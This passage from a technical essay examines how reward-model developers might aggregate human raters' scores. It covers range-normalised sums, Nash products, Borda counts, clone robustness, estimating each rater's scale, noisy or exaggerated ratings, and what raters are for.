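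Le Breton and Uriarte (1990), in *On the Robustness of the Impossibility Result in the Topological Approach*, observed that Chichilnisky's impossibility depends on this choice. As Lauwers reports, they allowed the group to be totally indifferent and treated total indifference as close to every preference. The group can then add everyone's arrows and rescale the sum to length one, or declare itself indifferent if the arrows cancel out. Greenfield and Zhang (2018), in *Null preference and the resolution of the topological social choice paradox*, developed the idea and proved that the group is indifferent exactly when people's preferences amount to a tie. When preferences form a circle or a sphere, such ties have probability zero if we pick preferences at random. This handles ties in the collective preference, but Ben's own arrow still has length one.

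One of the conditions from which Brandl derives the range-normalised sum uses the same notion of closeness for individuals as for the group. Taken literally, the condition is too strong for that rule. If every preference is close to total indifference, then replacing an indifferent Ben with any other Ben is a small change, however strongly the new Ben feels. A group that wasn't indifferent before would then have to keep exactly the same preferences. Under the range-normalised sum the group's preferences do change, since a Ben who agrees with Ann changes the winner. Restricting the condition to comparisons between situations in which the same people are indifferent avoids this problem, but then it doesn't constrain what happens as someone's preferences approach indifference.

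Brandl also mentions a requirement that adding a completely indifferent person should change nothing. Hardly anyone would object to this requirement, and the range-normalised sum satisfies it. The stability axiom extends it to people who are almost indifferent, and scale invariance rules out that extension.

Two other conditions in the literature come close to the axiom. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, require the outcome to change smoothly as we vary the member who joins a group. Under their other conditions, the outcome is a weighted average, and each member's weight is positive and varies smoothly with that member's characteristics. However, they only compare groups with different newcomers and don't compare either with the original group, so nothing requires a newcomer's weight to approach zero as the newcomer approaches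 indifference.

In *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains*, Fang (2026) works with rankings that may contain ties. If some people replace strict preferences with ties, the collective ranking may do the same, but it must not gain or reverse any strict preference. So once the group strictly prefers x to y, nobody can overturn this by breaking their own ties. If Ben could start out totally indifferent, he could never overturn a strict group preference, which is the same problem as in the derivation. Fang excludes total indifference for a different reason. Including it would fill the hole in every set of preferences, which would make the test for holes useless.

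### Whether faintness means anything

Someone who doubts that we can compare preferences between people will reject the axiom, because "faint" has no meaning without a common scale. Ben may care as much as Ann does but use very little of the slider. If so, two of the three people have a real preference for A, and it isn't strange for A to win once Ben joins.

The sceptic can also explain the jump. We can establish whether Ben has any preference at all without comparing him with anyone else. An election ignores a blank ballot but gives a full vote to someone who can barely choose between the candidates, and few people think this is unreasonable.

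Supporters of the axiom conclude instead that scale invariance is too strong a requirement. They can point out that an election gives everyone one vote partly because officials can't measure how much voters care, whereas a developer with scores has some evidence of how much raters care. That evidence is better when developers measure each rater's range over a wide set of responses, as in one of Peitler and Schlag's rules. Ben's 0.2 points then get little weight if Ben would score other responses at 0 and 100, and the problem arises only for someone who is nearly indifferent to everything. Such people may be rare, though a bored rater who leaves the slider near the middle for every response would look the same.

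Measurement error gives developers another reason to discount Ben. If Ben's scores for the same response typically moved by several points from one day to the next, a gap of 0.2 points would be almost no evidence of which response Ben prefers. We could measure this variation from Ben's scores alone, without comparing Ben's feelings to Cam's. Statistical methods that shrink unreliable scores towards an average discount them for the same reason. But this is a reason to distrust Ben's reported preference, and it would disappear if Ben gave the same scores every time. The stability axiom would still apply to a faint preference measured perfectly.

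I think the derivation leaves the sceptic's position intact, but it does make the price clear.

 

### Dividing by the range plus a constant

A developer who wants faint preferences to fade, but doesn't want people with wide ranges to dominate as they do in the raw sum, could divide each rater's scores by their range plus a constant. With a constant of 5 points, each score becomes

(score − worst) / (range + 5).

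| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Cam | 0 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Sum | 0.84 | 1.07 | 0.95 |

B stays on top when Ben joins. Cam's full range counts about 25 times as much as Ben's under this rule, 500 times as much in the raw sum, and the same in the range-normalised sum. A totally indifferent rater needs no special case, since a range of zero gives 0/5. The rule also satisfies the stability axiom, because a newcomer with range r can shift the gap between two responses by at most r/(r + 5), which approaches zero as r does. B leads C by 0.099 before Ben arrives, so a newcomer with a range below about 0.55 points could not displace B, whatever their preferences.

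Ben's influence increases smoothly with Ben's range. A overtakes B when the range passes about 8.5 points, so the original Ben, with a range of 10, still makes A the winner. Many faint preferences can also change the winner together. It would take 17 copies of the nearly indifferent Ben to put A ahead, compared with only one under the range-normalised sum and more than 650 under the raw sum.

A drawback is that the rule treats points as a shared unit. If we multiply Ben's scores by 500, A wins by 1.75 to 1.62. If Ben had only been using the slider sparingly, the constant would remove most of Ben's influence for no good reason. The rule also gives raters a motive to exaggerate, though a limited one if they already use a fair part of the slider. Ann could raise the weight of her full range from 0.80 to 0.95 by stretching her scores over the whole slider, while in the raw sum she could multiply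 it by five.

The size of the constant can also change the winner. With Ann, Cam and the nearly indifferent Ben, A wins when the constant is 0.1 and C wins when it is 20. A developer who picks 5 is deciding how many points a preference must span to count for half of its maximum, and is applying that number to every rater.

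## What should happen when a response is added

Developers add responses as well as raters. A new response can change which of A, B and C ranks highest, even if Ann, Ben and Cam keep the same preferences among those three. The table shows which of the original three ranks highest under each rule after each of three different additions.

| Added to A, B and C | Range-normalised sum | Nash product | Borda count |
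|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A | B | A |
| E, which Ann scores 100, Ben 95 and Cam 0 | C | B | A |
| D, which Ann scores 40, Ben 45 and Cam −100 | A | A | A |
| Two near-copies of B, which everyone ranks just below B | A | B | B |

Each added response disrupts a different rule. E widens Ann's range from 20 points to 60 and Ben's from 10 to 50, so their preference for A over C shrinks to a third of Ann's range and a fifth of Ben's. A's normalised total falls from 2 to 0.53 and B's from 1.8 to 0.92, while C's stays at 1, so the order changes from A, B, C to C, B, A. E itself wins with a total of 2, so the reversal matters only when the model can't give E, for example because a filter blocks it. B's Nash product is still 12 × 6 × 60 in raw points, because nobody's worst score has changed.

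D doubles Cam's range downwards. A used to be Cam's worst response and now lies halfway up Cam's scale, so its product rises from 0 to 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. B's product is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.288. Even if the model may mix responses, the best policy is now to give A every time. No rater prefers D to C, and Cam loathes it, yet its presence settles the choice between A and B. (Cam's −100 is off the slider, but we could rescale Cam's scores for A, B, C and D to 50, 80, 100 and 0 without changing any preference.)

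With two near-copies of B in the set, the Borda count gives 4 points for a first place and 3 for a second. A gets 4 points each from Ann and Ben and none from Cam, for a total of 8. B comes second on all three lists, so it gets 9.

### Additions that nobody finds worse

Adding E doesn't change how the Nash product ranks the old options, because the Nash product satisfies a property that Sprumont (2018), in *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences*, calls independence of harmless expansions. An added option is harmless if every person finds it at least as good as the option they originally found worst. Under this property, adding a harmless option must not change how the old options rank, even if the new one becomes someone's favourite. E is harmless, but D isn't, because at least one person finds it worse than all the old options.

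Sprumont's example concerns two diseases, each of which affects one patient. A good treatment is worth 0.5 to the patient who needs it, an excellent one is worth 1, and no treatment is worth 0. The range-normalised sum ranks a good treatment for the first disease alone equally with a good treatment for the second alone. If researchers then learn that an excellent treatment for the second disease is impossible, the second patient's range shrinks to 0.5, so a good treatment for that patient counts as 1 and the sum ranks it higher. Sprumont doesn't think this is necessarily immoral, but points out that the best possible outcome is often hard to identify, while the worst may be easy to identify. The Nash product ranks the two treatments equally in both cases, but this is weak evidence in its favour, because each treatment leaves one patient with nothing and so both products are 0.

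For gambles with known probabilities, only one rule satisfies the axiom, treats everyone alike, and respects unanimous preferences and unanimous indifference. It multiplies together each person's gain over their own worst option.

To see why, suppose x and y give people the same gains in one set of options as x′ and y′ give them in another. We can merge the two sets so that each person's worst options in both are equally bad. Every addition is then harmless, so each pair keeps its old order. In the merged set, everyone is indifferent between x and x′, and between y and y′, so the two pairs must rank the same way. The ranking of two options can therefore depend only on people's gains. Since the units of those gains are arbitrary, the earlier argument about (4, 1) and (2, 2) leads to ranking options by the product of the gains.

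Sprumont's 2018 theorem also covers people who disagree about probabilities. It uses a continuity condition instead of equal treatment, and it allows a weighted product whose exponents may depend on people's beliefs but not on their utilities. Unlike Nakamura and Kaneko's version, it doesn't need one outcome that everybody finds worst.

A mirror-image axiom would protect the ranking against D by requiring that an addition change nothing if nobody likes it better than their original favourite. Together with the same Pareto and equal-treatment conditions, it leads to a rule that multiplies how far each person falls short of their favourite and ranks the smallest product first. For Ann, Ben and Cam the products are 0 for A, 0.064 for B and 0 for C, so the compromise comes last. A coin toss between A and C does even worse, at 0.125. With many raters, nearly every response would be somebody's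 favourite and would tie for first place, and few people would accept these results to protect the ranking against D.

The case for Sprumont's axiom therefore depends on the worst option being easier to identify than the best. A patient without treatment has a clear worst outcome, but a prompt has no obvious worst answer. Developers who want a model to avoid abusive replies may collect such replies on purpose, and any of them can have the same effect as D.

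### Two theorems about the reference set

Peitler and Schlag distinguish the menu, meaning the options now available, from the set of all possible options. In their version of Arrow's framework, independence means that people's preferences about options outside the menu don't affect the ranking within it. Menu independence means that removing an option from the menu doesn't change how the others rank. Since no rule can satisfy both along with their other conditions, they weaken one at a time.

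Both weakenings make an exception for options that are not "comparable" to the rest. An option is comparable to a set if each person is indifferent between it and some gamble among the set's members. The gamble can differ from person to person, so the option only has to lie within everyone's existing range. The near-copies of B are comparable to A, B and C. D is not, because it is below Cam's range, and neither is E, because it is above Ann's and Ben's.

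| Kept in full | Weakened | The only rule left |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Removing an option from the menu must leave the ranking alone only if the option is comparable to those that remain. | The range-normalised sum, with each person's range set by the menu |
| Menu independence | Preferences about options outside the menu must not matter only if those options are comparable to the rest. | The range-normalised sum, with each person's range set by all possible options |

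Dhillon and Mertens derived the second rule from different conditions. Both theorems assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people. A thousand raters would require 2,004 possible options, which is easily met when the options are texts.

Harsanyi's theorem gives a weighted sum, so the proof only has to show that the weights are equal on the 0-to-1 scale. For the menu rule, it adds three responses to A, B and C. Each is as good as the best existing response for a different rater and as bad as the worst for the other two. The new responses are comparable, so they can't affect how A, B and C rank. Under the conditions, the labels of the new responses don't matter either, and swapping two raters turns one new response into another, so all three must tie. In the weighted sum, each new response's total is the weight of the one rater who scores it 1, so the three weights are equal.

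The two rules give different results if E turns out to infringe someone's copyright and the developer has to withdraw it. E is no longer on the menu, so the menu rule picks A again. The other rule keeps E in the reference set, because E is still a possible response, and picks C.

### Whether the context should count

Peitler and Schlag defend menu dependence with an example from Amartya Sen. A dinner guest may leave the last apple in the basket but take an apple if there are two. The example is convincing because taking the last apple is rude, so the second apple changes what the guest is doing by taking one. Adding E doesn't change A or C in this way, as they are the same texts as before.

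A better reason to let E count is that it shows Ann can care three times as much about something else as she cares about getting A instead of C, and that Ben can care five times as much. In Pearce's kindergarten example, the children's own deaths put the toys in perspective in the same way. But what E shows about Ann and Ben remains true after the developer withdraws it, so this argument supports the rule that looks at all possible options over the menu rule, which would stop using that information once E was gone.

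The argument also assumes that the search for good responses has been fair to everyone. E happened to suit Ann and Ben, but Cam might be just as delighted by a response nobody has written yet. Suppose the developer finds such a response, which Cam would score at 300 on an extended scale and which is no better than C for Ann and Ben. Cam's range triples, and A leads B again by 0.53 to 0.52, with C at 0.33. Until someone finds that response, Ann and Ben lose influence over the choice among A, B and C only because the batch contains a response they love.

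Some problems have natural limits that prevent this. In one of Peitler and Schlag's applications, a firm charges students $20 and adults $35, and a government considers requiring a single price of $30. Consumers' total surplus (what they would be willing to pay minus what they do pay) would rise from $71,250 to $82,500, but the students' share would fall from $10,000 to $2,500. The firm's costs, assumed to be zero, set a natural lower limit on prices. As a fraction of what each group would gain at that limit, the students' surplus falls from 0.25 to 0.06, while the adults' rises from 0.25 to 0.33. If the groups are the same size, the rule based on all possible prices keeps the separate prices. The menu rule uses only the two options and produces a tie, because each group gives 1 to the policy it prefers.

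Without natural limits, the choice of reference set can decide the result. Adding a milder version of E, scored 80 by Ann, 65 by Ben and 0 by Cam, would put B ahead of both A and C by 1.2 to 1. So a developer who chooses which responses to add can make any of the original three win, much as one who chooses Cam's unit could under the raw sum.

Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who may tailor the context can justify almost any choice, and recommend one of their two rules. They suggest the menu rule for bargaining and for cases where nobody knows what people think of options outside the menu. They suggest the other for public policy, where decisions often come two options at a time and ought to be consistent. Reward modelling fits both descriptions, because a reward model has to be consistent across many pairs of responses and its developers have no ratings of responses they never showed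 anyone.

### Near-copies in reward learning

Near-copies of B lie within everyone's range, so they don't affect the range-normalised sum or the Nash product. They can affect standard reward models, which under ideal conditions rank responses by their Borda scores. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed that voting rules should satisfy independence of clones, which roughly means that adding duplicates of a candidate must not change the outcome. A win by one of the duplicates counts as a win for the original.

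The Borda count can fail this test. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that if at least one voter prefers b to a, adding enough clones of b will make b beat a, however large a's lead was. For instance, if 999 of 1,000 raters prefer a to b, adding 999 copies that every rater ranks just below b makes b win by 999,001 points to 999,000.

These examples depend on raters consistently ranking the original above its copies. If Ann, Ben and Cam couldn't tell the copies of B apart and ordered them at random, B would average 6 points and A would still win with 8. Real near-copies are often that hard to distinguish, which might protect reward models from this problem.

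*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that they are not. Its example has three responses, here called X, Y and Z, and three types of rater.

| Share of raters | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| 40% | X, Y, Z |
| 30% | Z, X, Y |
| 30% | Y, Z, X |

Each rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with odds of ten to one that the rater picks a response over the one ranked just below it. On average, X wins 53% of comparisons with a response drawn from the set, Y wins 50% and Z wins 47%, counting a response's comparison with itself as half a win. Adding an exact copy of Z to the set changes the figures to 51% for X, 53% for Y and 48% for Z, so Y now gets the highest reward. The copy helps Y because Y beats Z 64% of the time, while X beats Z only 45% of the time. This happens even if every rater is indifferent between Z and its copy.

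A developer can find and merge exact copies, but language models rarely repeat a long answer word for word. Halpern and colleagues explain that models tend to produce many paraphrases of a few underlying answers, and that the number of paraphrases of each depends as much on sampling and filtering as on what people want.

### Weighting responses by the space around them

Procaccia and colleagues therefore define robustness to approximate clones. They represent each response as a point in space, for example with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. For any set of responses and any tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that, when a new response is added within ε of an old one, the two get rewards within δ of each other and no old response's reward changes by more than δ. The definition assumes that we know how often the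 whole population prefers each response to every other, so it does not cover changes due to sampling error.

Their remedy gives each response a weight w, equal to the share of the whole space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the set. Training then minimises

−Σ w(x)w(y)P(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x)r(x)²,

where P(x, y) is the share of comparisons in which people choose x over y. The first sum is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, with each comparison multiplied by the weights of both responses. The second keeps the rewards from growing too large, and the positive number λ sets its strength.

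For example, if the space is a unit square with responses at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a fourth response at (0.9, 1), it takes over most of the region around (1, 1). The new response gets a weight of 0.395, and the weight of (1, 1) falls to 0.025. Together they have 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 that (1, 1) had alone, and the other two weights fall only to 0.34 and 0.24. As the new response moves closer to (1, 1), their combined weight approaches 0.375.

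Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust if each rater's utilities change gradually across the space. Its rewards rank responses by a weighted win rate, in which a win over y counts in proportion to w(y). In the example with X, Y and Z, the copy would share Z's weight, so X would stay ahead. The method also approximates ordinary training on comparisons of every response in the space, using the nearest rated response in place of each missing one.

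The guarantee is that rewards change only slightly, so a near-copy can still reverse the order of two responses that are almost tied. Voting theory suggests this is unavoidable. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) proves that the outcome of any voting rule that follows the majority when there are only two candidates can depend on a near-clone, however strictly we define "near". According to Halpern and colleagues, exact copies leave maximal lotteries unchanged, but arbitrarily close copies can affect them.

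Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on text. GPT-4o-mini wrote short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, and then simulated three types of rater who each loved one topic, mildly liked another and had no interest in the third. The researchers collected 1,000 comparisons, then another 1,000 after adding "restaurants" as a fourth topic, which made descriptions about food more common. Standard training gave romance the highest average reward on the first dataset and art the highest on the second. With the weighted loss, the averages hardly changed and romance stayed highest.

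The simulated raters had the same circular preferences as the raters in the proof, with romance as X, art as Y and food as Z. The experiment therefore confirms that the mechanism works in a neural network trained on real text, even though most responses appeared in only one comparison. It can't show how often near-copies change the result in practice, as Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge. They add that a model simply asked to describe Paris might not produce such distinct categories.

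### Who chooses the reference set

The weighted loss makes the number of copies matter much less, but somebody still has to choose the space that determines the weights. In the Paris experiment, the space was a cube with 1,500 dimensions, and most of that cube may correspond to nothing anyone would write. The researchers also tried a smaller region around the observed responses, and romance won there too. In general, though, a response that sits alone in a large region gets a large weight, so every other response's reward depends heavily on how it compares with that one. Enlarging the space in one direction gives more weight to the responses on that side.

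The measure of distance also matters. "Take two tablets" and "take twelve tablets" are nearly the same text, and an embedding model may place them close together, but the difference matters to a patient. If utilities change that sharply over short distances, the guarantee applies only to much closer pairs. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the developer no longer has to detect duplicates but must specify when two responses count as close.

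Weighting can't add answers that are missing from the batch, and a batch written by a language model is missing many. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that even responses from several different models were too similar for common training methods to learn how people differ on two of the main dimensions along which values vary worldwide. It proposes sampling responses so that including one makes similar ones less likely, and the researchers used this method to collect the Community Alignment dataset.

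A uniform batch also distorts the range-normalised sum. People who would care most about an answer that nobody generated may have narrow ranges over the answers they see, so their weak preferences among those answers get large weights. Adding the missing answer would reduce their influence over the choice among the others, as adding E reduced Ann's and Ben's.

Over several rounds of training, the rule can also affect which responses are in its reference set. If each new version of the model writes the next batch, responses like the previous winner become more common, and under the Borda count their number can affect the next winner. Developers can reduce this effect by drawing responses from other models or from people. They can also fix the sampling method and the measure of similarity before they see any ratings. Otherwise, someone who knew the scores of Ann, Ben and Cam could add E to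 help C, or a few copies of B to help B, and describe either choice as a more diverse or more thorough sample.

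## What differences between raters' scores measure

Even after a developer has chosen which responses to compare, Cam's 100-point range could reflect strong feeling, a habit of using the whole slider, random error or exaggeration. Adding up the raw scores treats the whole range as strength of feeling, so the case for doing so depends on ruling out the other explanations.

### A model of how people use the slider

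A simple statistical model of rating assumes that

score = aᵢ + bᵢ × utility + noise.

Here aᵢ is rater i's general scoring level, bᵢ is the number of points the rater uses for each unit of utility, and the noise is whatever would change if the rater scored the same response again. The b's, unlike the a's, can affect which response has the highest total, but we can't infer the b's from the scores.

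| | Points per unit of utility (b) | Difference in utility between A and C | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Cam, caring five times as much as Ann | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Cam, caring as much as Ann | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Cam, caring half as much as Ann | 10 | 10 | 100 |

The scores depend only on b times the difference in utility. Collecting more scores gives a more precise estimate of this product but can't separate b from the difference in utility. Cam's choices among gambles can't separate them either, because they don't fix the unit of utility. A developer therefore has to assume that raters have something in common. Using the raw sum means assuming that b is the same for everyone. If the developer instead uses the range-normalised sum and reads it as a measure of feeling, the assumption is that everyone has the same range of utilities.

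Random variation could supply a common unit for comparing raters' scores, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model, if everyone's feelings fluctuate equally. Suppose Ann's scores for the same response vary by about 2 points from day to day and Cam's by about 10. Each rater's range of scores is ten times as large as this variation, so on this assumption they care equally. But the variation might come from careless use of the slider rather than from changes in feeling.

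The equation also assumes that a one-point difference means the same amount anywhere on a person's slider. Researchers who study well-being nearly always make this assumption, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) tests how far their findings depend on it by stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others. Each person's choices among gambles would help check whether the assumption holds for them.

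### Asking everyone about the same case

Survey researchers sometimes estimate b by having everyone rate the same fictional people. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), participants read about characters whose lives ranged from generally healthy to severely affected by mental and physical illness. They rated each character's satisfaction from 0 to 10, taking the character's perspective. Since everyone read the same descriptions, the researchers could use differences in the ratings to correct for how people use the scale.

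A developer could calibrate raters' scores by asking each rater how well two sample answers would satisfy a described user. Suppose Ann scores the samples 40 points apart and Cam scores them 100 points apart. Ann's 20-point preference for A over C is then half her gap between the samples, and Cam's 100-point preference for C over A is his whole gap. After this correction, Cam's preference counts as twice as strong as Ann's instead of five times. The correction assumes that Ann and Cam perceive the same difference between the samples. If Cam has been in the described user's position and sees more at stake, the correction will understate how much he cares.

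*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a related method, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of hate speech. The model predicts the odds that a rater picks one category, such as "strongly agree", over the category just below it. The logarithm of these odds equals the comment's hatefulness minus the difficulty of the survey question, the severity of the rater and a threshold for the category. A comment must therefore be more hateful for a more severe rater to have the same odds of picking the higher category.

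Severity, like the offset *a*, corrects for a rater who is always reluctant, but not for one who spreads answers more widely. The Rasch tradition builds in comparability by requiring invariance, which means that the comparison of two comments shouldn't depend on who judged them. This requirement is sensible when raters are measuring a property of the comments, but harder to accept when each rater is reporting what they want from a model.

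### Estimating each rater's scale from a shared reward model

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) estimated a and b for 1,394 participants in PRISM, the dataset with the 100-point slider. Raj first trained one reward model on everyone's preferences and used its predictions in place of utility, then fitted a separate line to each participant's scores to get that person's a and b. But some participants had given only six scores, and a line fitted to six noisy points is unreliable.

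PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. It pulls each person's estimates towards the population average:

new b = ω × (the person's own b) + (1 − ω) × (the average b), with ω = τ²/(τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance of the true values between people, and V is the error variance of this person's estimate. When a person has few ratings, V is large and the average gets most of the weight. The same formula applies to a. With Raj's figures for PRISM, ω for a is about 0.56 after six ratings and 0.97 after 144. If someone's scores run 10 points above average, PEBS will estimate that they run about 5.6 points high after six ratings and 9.7 after 144.

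| Method of predicting held-out scores | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| The same line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| Separate lines, shrunk towards the average | 23.33 |

Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.58% compared with using one line for everyone. The reduction was 5.88% when Raj predicted scores in conversations that the fit hadn't used, and 9.66% on PluriHarms, a set of ratings of how harmful prompts are. But predictions got worse for 28.1% of the PRISM participants. Shrinkage was also worse than one line for everyone with three ratings per person, though it was better with five.

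Most of the improvement came from the a's. Shrinking them alone reduced the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for the b's alone. The a's helped even after Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the responses. Since the a's can't change which response has the highest total, most of this gain is irrelevant to whether Cam should count for more than Ann. Predictions of which response a person would prefer were right for 68.34% of pairs with or without shrinkage.

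Raj describes b as the rate at which each person converts model reward to points, but b would also be twice as large for someone who cared twice as much about every response. Disagreement affects b too. Standard training gave A, B and C rewards of 0.47, 0 and −0.47, so Ann's b would be about 21 and Cam's about −106, which is negative because Cam's tastes are the opposite of Ann's. If Cam had given few ratings, shrinkage would pull Cam's b towards the average, as if part of the disagreement were error. Raj recommends checking what happens to minority raters when unusual views matter. Grouping people by age, education, politics or similar traits wouldn't replace individual estimates, because those traits explained almost none of the variation in a and b.

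### Two thresholds for every response

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, estimate how widely opinions of a response vary, as well as its average reward. They assume that utilities for a response follow a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s. The chance that someone picks the first of two responses is then

Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

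where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Doubling every r and every s leaves all these chances the same, so even unlimited choices can't determine the unit.

Their solution is to label each response as above or below two fixed thresholds, such as "acceptable" and "good". Two fixed points set the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for a thermometer. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of judgements put a response above the first and 50% above the second. The lower threshold is then one standard deviation below the mean and the upper one is at the mean, so the mean r and the standard deviation s are both 1. If another response clears the lower threshold only 69% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time, its r is also 1 but its s is 2. The two responses are equally good on average, so pairwise choices alone would show a tie, but opinions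 of the second are twice as spread out.

To produce the labels in their experiments, Fang and colleagues had a separate reward model or a language model score every response, then placed the thresholds at fixed percentiles of those scores. They trained reward models on four datasets in which raters often disagreed. On one of them, MultiPref, labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised accuracy on the RewardBench test from 71.7% with a standard reward model to 80.4%, but accuracy on the PPE-P test fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. Some of the improvement may come simply from adding a capable AI judge's opinion to the data, and the unit of reward comes from the judge's scores rather than from the raters.

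The method also estimates an s for each response but no values for individual raters, so s mixes disagreement between raters with each rater's own inconsistency. To compare Ann with Cam, a developer would have to ask both of them for threshold labels and assume that the step from "acceptable" to "good" is equally large for both. This would also put everyone on the same range, with words marking the ends instead of the best and worst responses in the batch.

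### Raters who choose more or less consistently

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, put the differences between people into how reliably they choose. In their model, the chance of choosing y over z is

σ(k × (r(y) − r(z))),

where everyone shares the reward function r, and k depends on characteristics such as age and experience with language models. The larger someone's k, the more consistently they pick the response with the higher reward.

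Liu and colleagues interpret k as rationality, but a rater who cares more will also have a larger k, even without choosing more carefully. Doubling every k and halving every reward does not change the predictions, so Liu and colleagues have to fix part of the formula for k in advance.

"Aggregating Human Feedback When Raters' Preference Intensities Are Not Comparable" applies the model to 42,306 pairs of PRISM responses, treating the higher-scored response in each pair as the participant's choice. Compared with the baseline groups, k was 0.283 higher for participants aged 55 to 64, 0.203 higher for those somewhat familiar with language models, and only 0.009 higher for those fluent in English. Older participants may have judged the answers more carefully, which is how the model interprets a higher k, or the answers may have mattered more to them.

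The shared reward function causes a worse problem when tastes conflict. The model allows k to be negative, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of inexpert or even adversarial labelling. Suppose people in Cam's position share some characteristic that the model takes as input. If they consistently choose C over A while most others do the opposite, the best fit may give them a negative k. Each time Cam chose C, the estimated reward of A would then go up. This is the right correction for someone who misread the instructions and labelled backwards, but not for a patient who needs a different answer.

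### Scores without a stable preference behind them

All these methods assume that a rater has a utility for each response. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that many ratings don't reflect any stable preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a change of wording can change the answer.

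In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases where the same person had scored two very similar exchanges, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a participant rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 for harm and a reworded version of much the same request at 0. Across all pairs with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

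They also classified 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange, and judged that 25 showed no real attitude and 14 showed a preference constructed on the spot. These proportions are weak evidence, because the classification depended partly on whether the content seemed to give anyone a reason to care. PRISM participants also often scored several answers side by side. If people treat the ends of the slider as the worst and best answers on offer, the same greeting may deserve a lower score when the answers beside it are better.

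In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the participants gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. This may be partly because someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Leaving out the most inconsistent participants changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

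Random answers are a particular problem for methods that treat the spread of a rater's scores as information. A rater who placed the slider at random for three responses would have an average range of 50 points, two and a half times Ann's. This would count as strong feeling in the raw sum, and the random scores would get as much weight as Ann's real preference in the range-normalised sum. Developers can detect the problem by asking for some scores twice, because random scores won't follow the same pattern the second time.

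Disagreement between people is weaker evidence of noise than one person contradicting themselves. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether responses to prompts were acceptable. Each prompt had three responses and was judged by three people. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two responses had majority support. They see this as evidence that several answers can be valid at once. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957 or to the federation's enlargement in 1963.

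But the participants accepted 65% of responses, and accepting that share at random would have left about 80% of prompts with two or more responses that had majority support. Their written reasons, some of which reflected coherent local or cultural points of view, are better evidence. These reasons also suggest that a rater's scores may span a narrow range because all three answers are fine.

### Exaggeration

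A rater with a stable preference can still misreport it. Under the raw sum, C wins with 185 points. If Ann stretches her scores for A, B and C from 60, 52 and 40 to 100, 60 and 0, B wins with 171 points, against 155 for A and 145 for C. The winner is now her second choice instead of her least favourite. B is still 60% of the way up her scale, so the exaggeration can't be detected from her scores. If Ben does the same, the totals become 200, 180 and 100, and A wins. These totals are 100 times those of the range-normalised sum, because the two rules are equivalent once every rater stretches their scores to the ends of the slider.

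Under the range-normalised sum, a rater gains nothing by stretching their scores but can gain by moving the middle response. If Cam makes B win by scoring it as highly as C, Ann can respond by scoring B as low as C, which puts A back in the lead by 2 to 1.6. If Ben also scores B as low as C, every normalised score is 0 or 1, so the rule becomes approval voting and no longer uses the fact that B is 60% of the way up everyone's scale.

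*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a training method as strategyproof if nobody can gain by reporting false preferences, whatever the others report. A looser version allows gains of up to a small amount ε. Since ε is the same for everyone, the looser version treats people's utilities as comparable.

How much exaggeration to expect depends on who the raters are. A paid worker who will never use the model has little reason to manipulate it and may have more reason to hurry. Members of a public panel on a political question have an obvious motive to exaggerate.

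### What the raters are for

Whether a developer should want to measure raters' feelings at all also depends on who the raters are. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or have authority to decide how the model should behave. Coyne assigns different questions to each role, and the last column of the table adds what could set a rater's weight for each.

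| Question | Role of the raters | What could set a rater's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extending the designers' judgement | How well the rater predicts the designers' judgement |
| Is this advice about a medicine's dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | How often the rater is right about such facts |
| Is it offensive to repeat certain words from popular songs? | Evidence about a community's views | How many people the rater represents |
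| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Authority | An equal say for each rater |

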